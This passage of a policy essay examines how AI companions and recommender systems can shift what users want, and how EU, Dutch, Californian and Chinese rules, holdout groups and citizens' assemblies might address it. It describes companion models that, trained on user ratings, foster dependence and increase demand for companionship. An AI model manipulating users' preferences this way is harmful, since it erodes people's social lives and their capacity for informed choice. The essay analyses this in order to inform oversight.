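The model has one platform and concerns mistaken beliefs about quality, but its logic also applies to rivals competing for new customers. In the month-long companion trial, warm versions had their biggest lead over cold ones in the first session, so a company offering a cooler companion would look worst during a free trial, when customers choose. Since a month with a warm version also increased demand for companionship, competition between companion apps would reward whichever app was best at creating that demand.

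### What the laws reach

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of broken feedback. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a company can violate it without meaning to. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

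However, the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. It would be difficult to bring a case about a user who gradually comes to prefer an app to her friends and says she is happy. A regulator would have to show what she would have chosen without the app. Researchers face the same problem, but the regulator would also have to argue against the company's lawyers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. People can compare this version with the normal feed, and no official has to decide which influences are bad. But users have to choose it, and platforms can make that tedious. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed after they had opted out. The digital rights group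 Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal. The option may also come too late for some people, since switching off X's algorithm did not undo the shift in attitudes that switching it on had produced.

The European Commission has begun to enforce the Digital Services Act against large platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, partly because of endless scrolling and the personalised recommender. The TikTok case is closer to changing what users want than to deceiving them, because TikTok doesn't mislead them about what the next video is.

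California's companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining rules protect people from confusion and acute danger. Participants in the companion trial talked to their model for only a few minutes a day, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder.

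China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services grew out of a draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft went further than California's law by telling companies not to make replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the design, and to let users leave easily. These clauses address what people come to want, but a company that trained its model on users' ratings could produce dependence without making it a goal. The draft also told companies to train on data that reflects "core socialist values", so the same rules that would limit a company's influence over users would increase the state's, which is the shifted burden Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

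### Keeping something to compare with

All these laws would be easier to enforce if somebody knew what people would have wanted without the product. Kulveit and colleagues list the lack of "external reference points" as one reason lost influence is hard to measure. They suggest tracking, for example, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI become, and how much of the most popular culture people still make.

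The most direct way to see whether an AI feature changes what people want is to compare people who have it with people who don't. Twitter kept a group without its ranking algorithm when it introduced it, and regulators could require large companies that offer AI companions and assistants to do something similar with new features. With 10,000 randomly chosen people in each group, an annual survey could reliably detect a difference of about two percentage points in, for example, the share who would rather spend an evening with friends, even if users hadn't noticed any change themselves.

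Such a group cannot show what spreads from person to person, because its members live among everyone else. Releasing a product in some places before others avoids this problem. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) later compared colleges that had it with those that did not yet, and found that its arrival made students' mental health worse. Nobody had planned the staggered release as an experiment, and this comparison is impossible when a product reaches every country on the same day.

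Someone outside the company has to see the results. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request platforms' internal data to study risks to society, and the fine against X suggests that the Commission takes this access seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor want legal protection for outside researchers and public reporting of harmful incidents. Incident reports would catch an app that encouraged a suicide, but would probably miss one that led a million people to each see their friends a little less, because no single user would have an incident to report.

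In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public study an issue over several weekends and make recommendations. Assemblies are better at correcting beliefs than wants, because members arrive with whatever preferences AI has given them. An assembly would be more useful if it met before a product spread and listed the results it would consider bad. Ten years later, another assembly could compare that list with what had happened. It could disagree with the earlier assembly, as later generations may rightly have preferred the bigger rural school, but it would have to know that it was disagreeing. Organisers could also reserve seats for people who had never used the product or had given it up.

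Having several suppliers helps only if they differ. In Pew's survey, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot. Americans therefore have some choice, but models from different companies mostly lean the same way. Three companion apps that all earn more when people want more companionship would push users in the same direction as a single app would. A service with a different source of income, such as one run by a public library or a health service that gains nothing from longer conversations, would add more variety than a fourth app.
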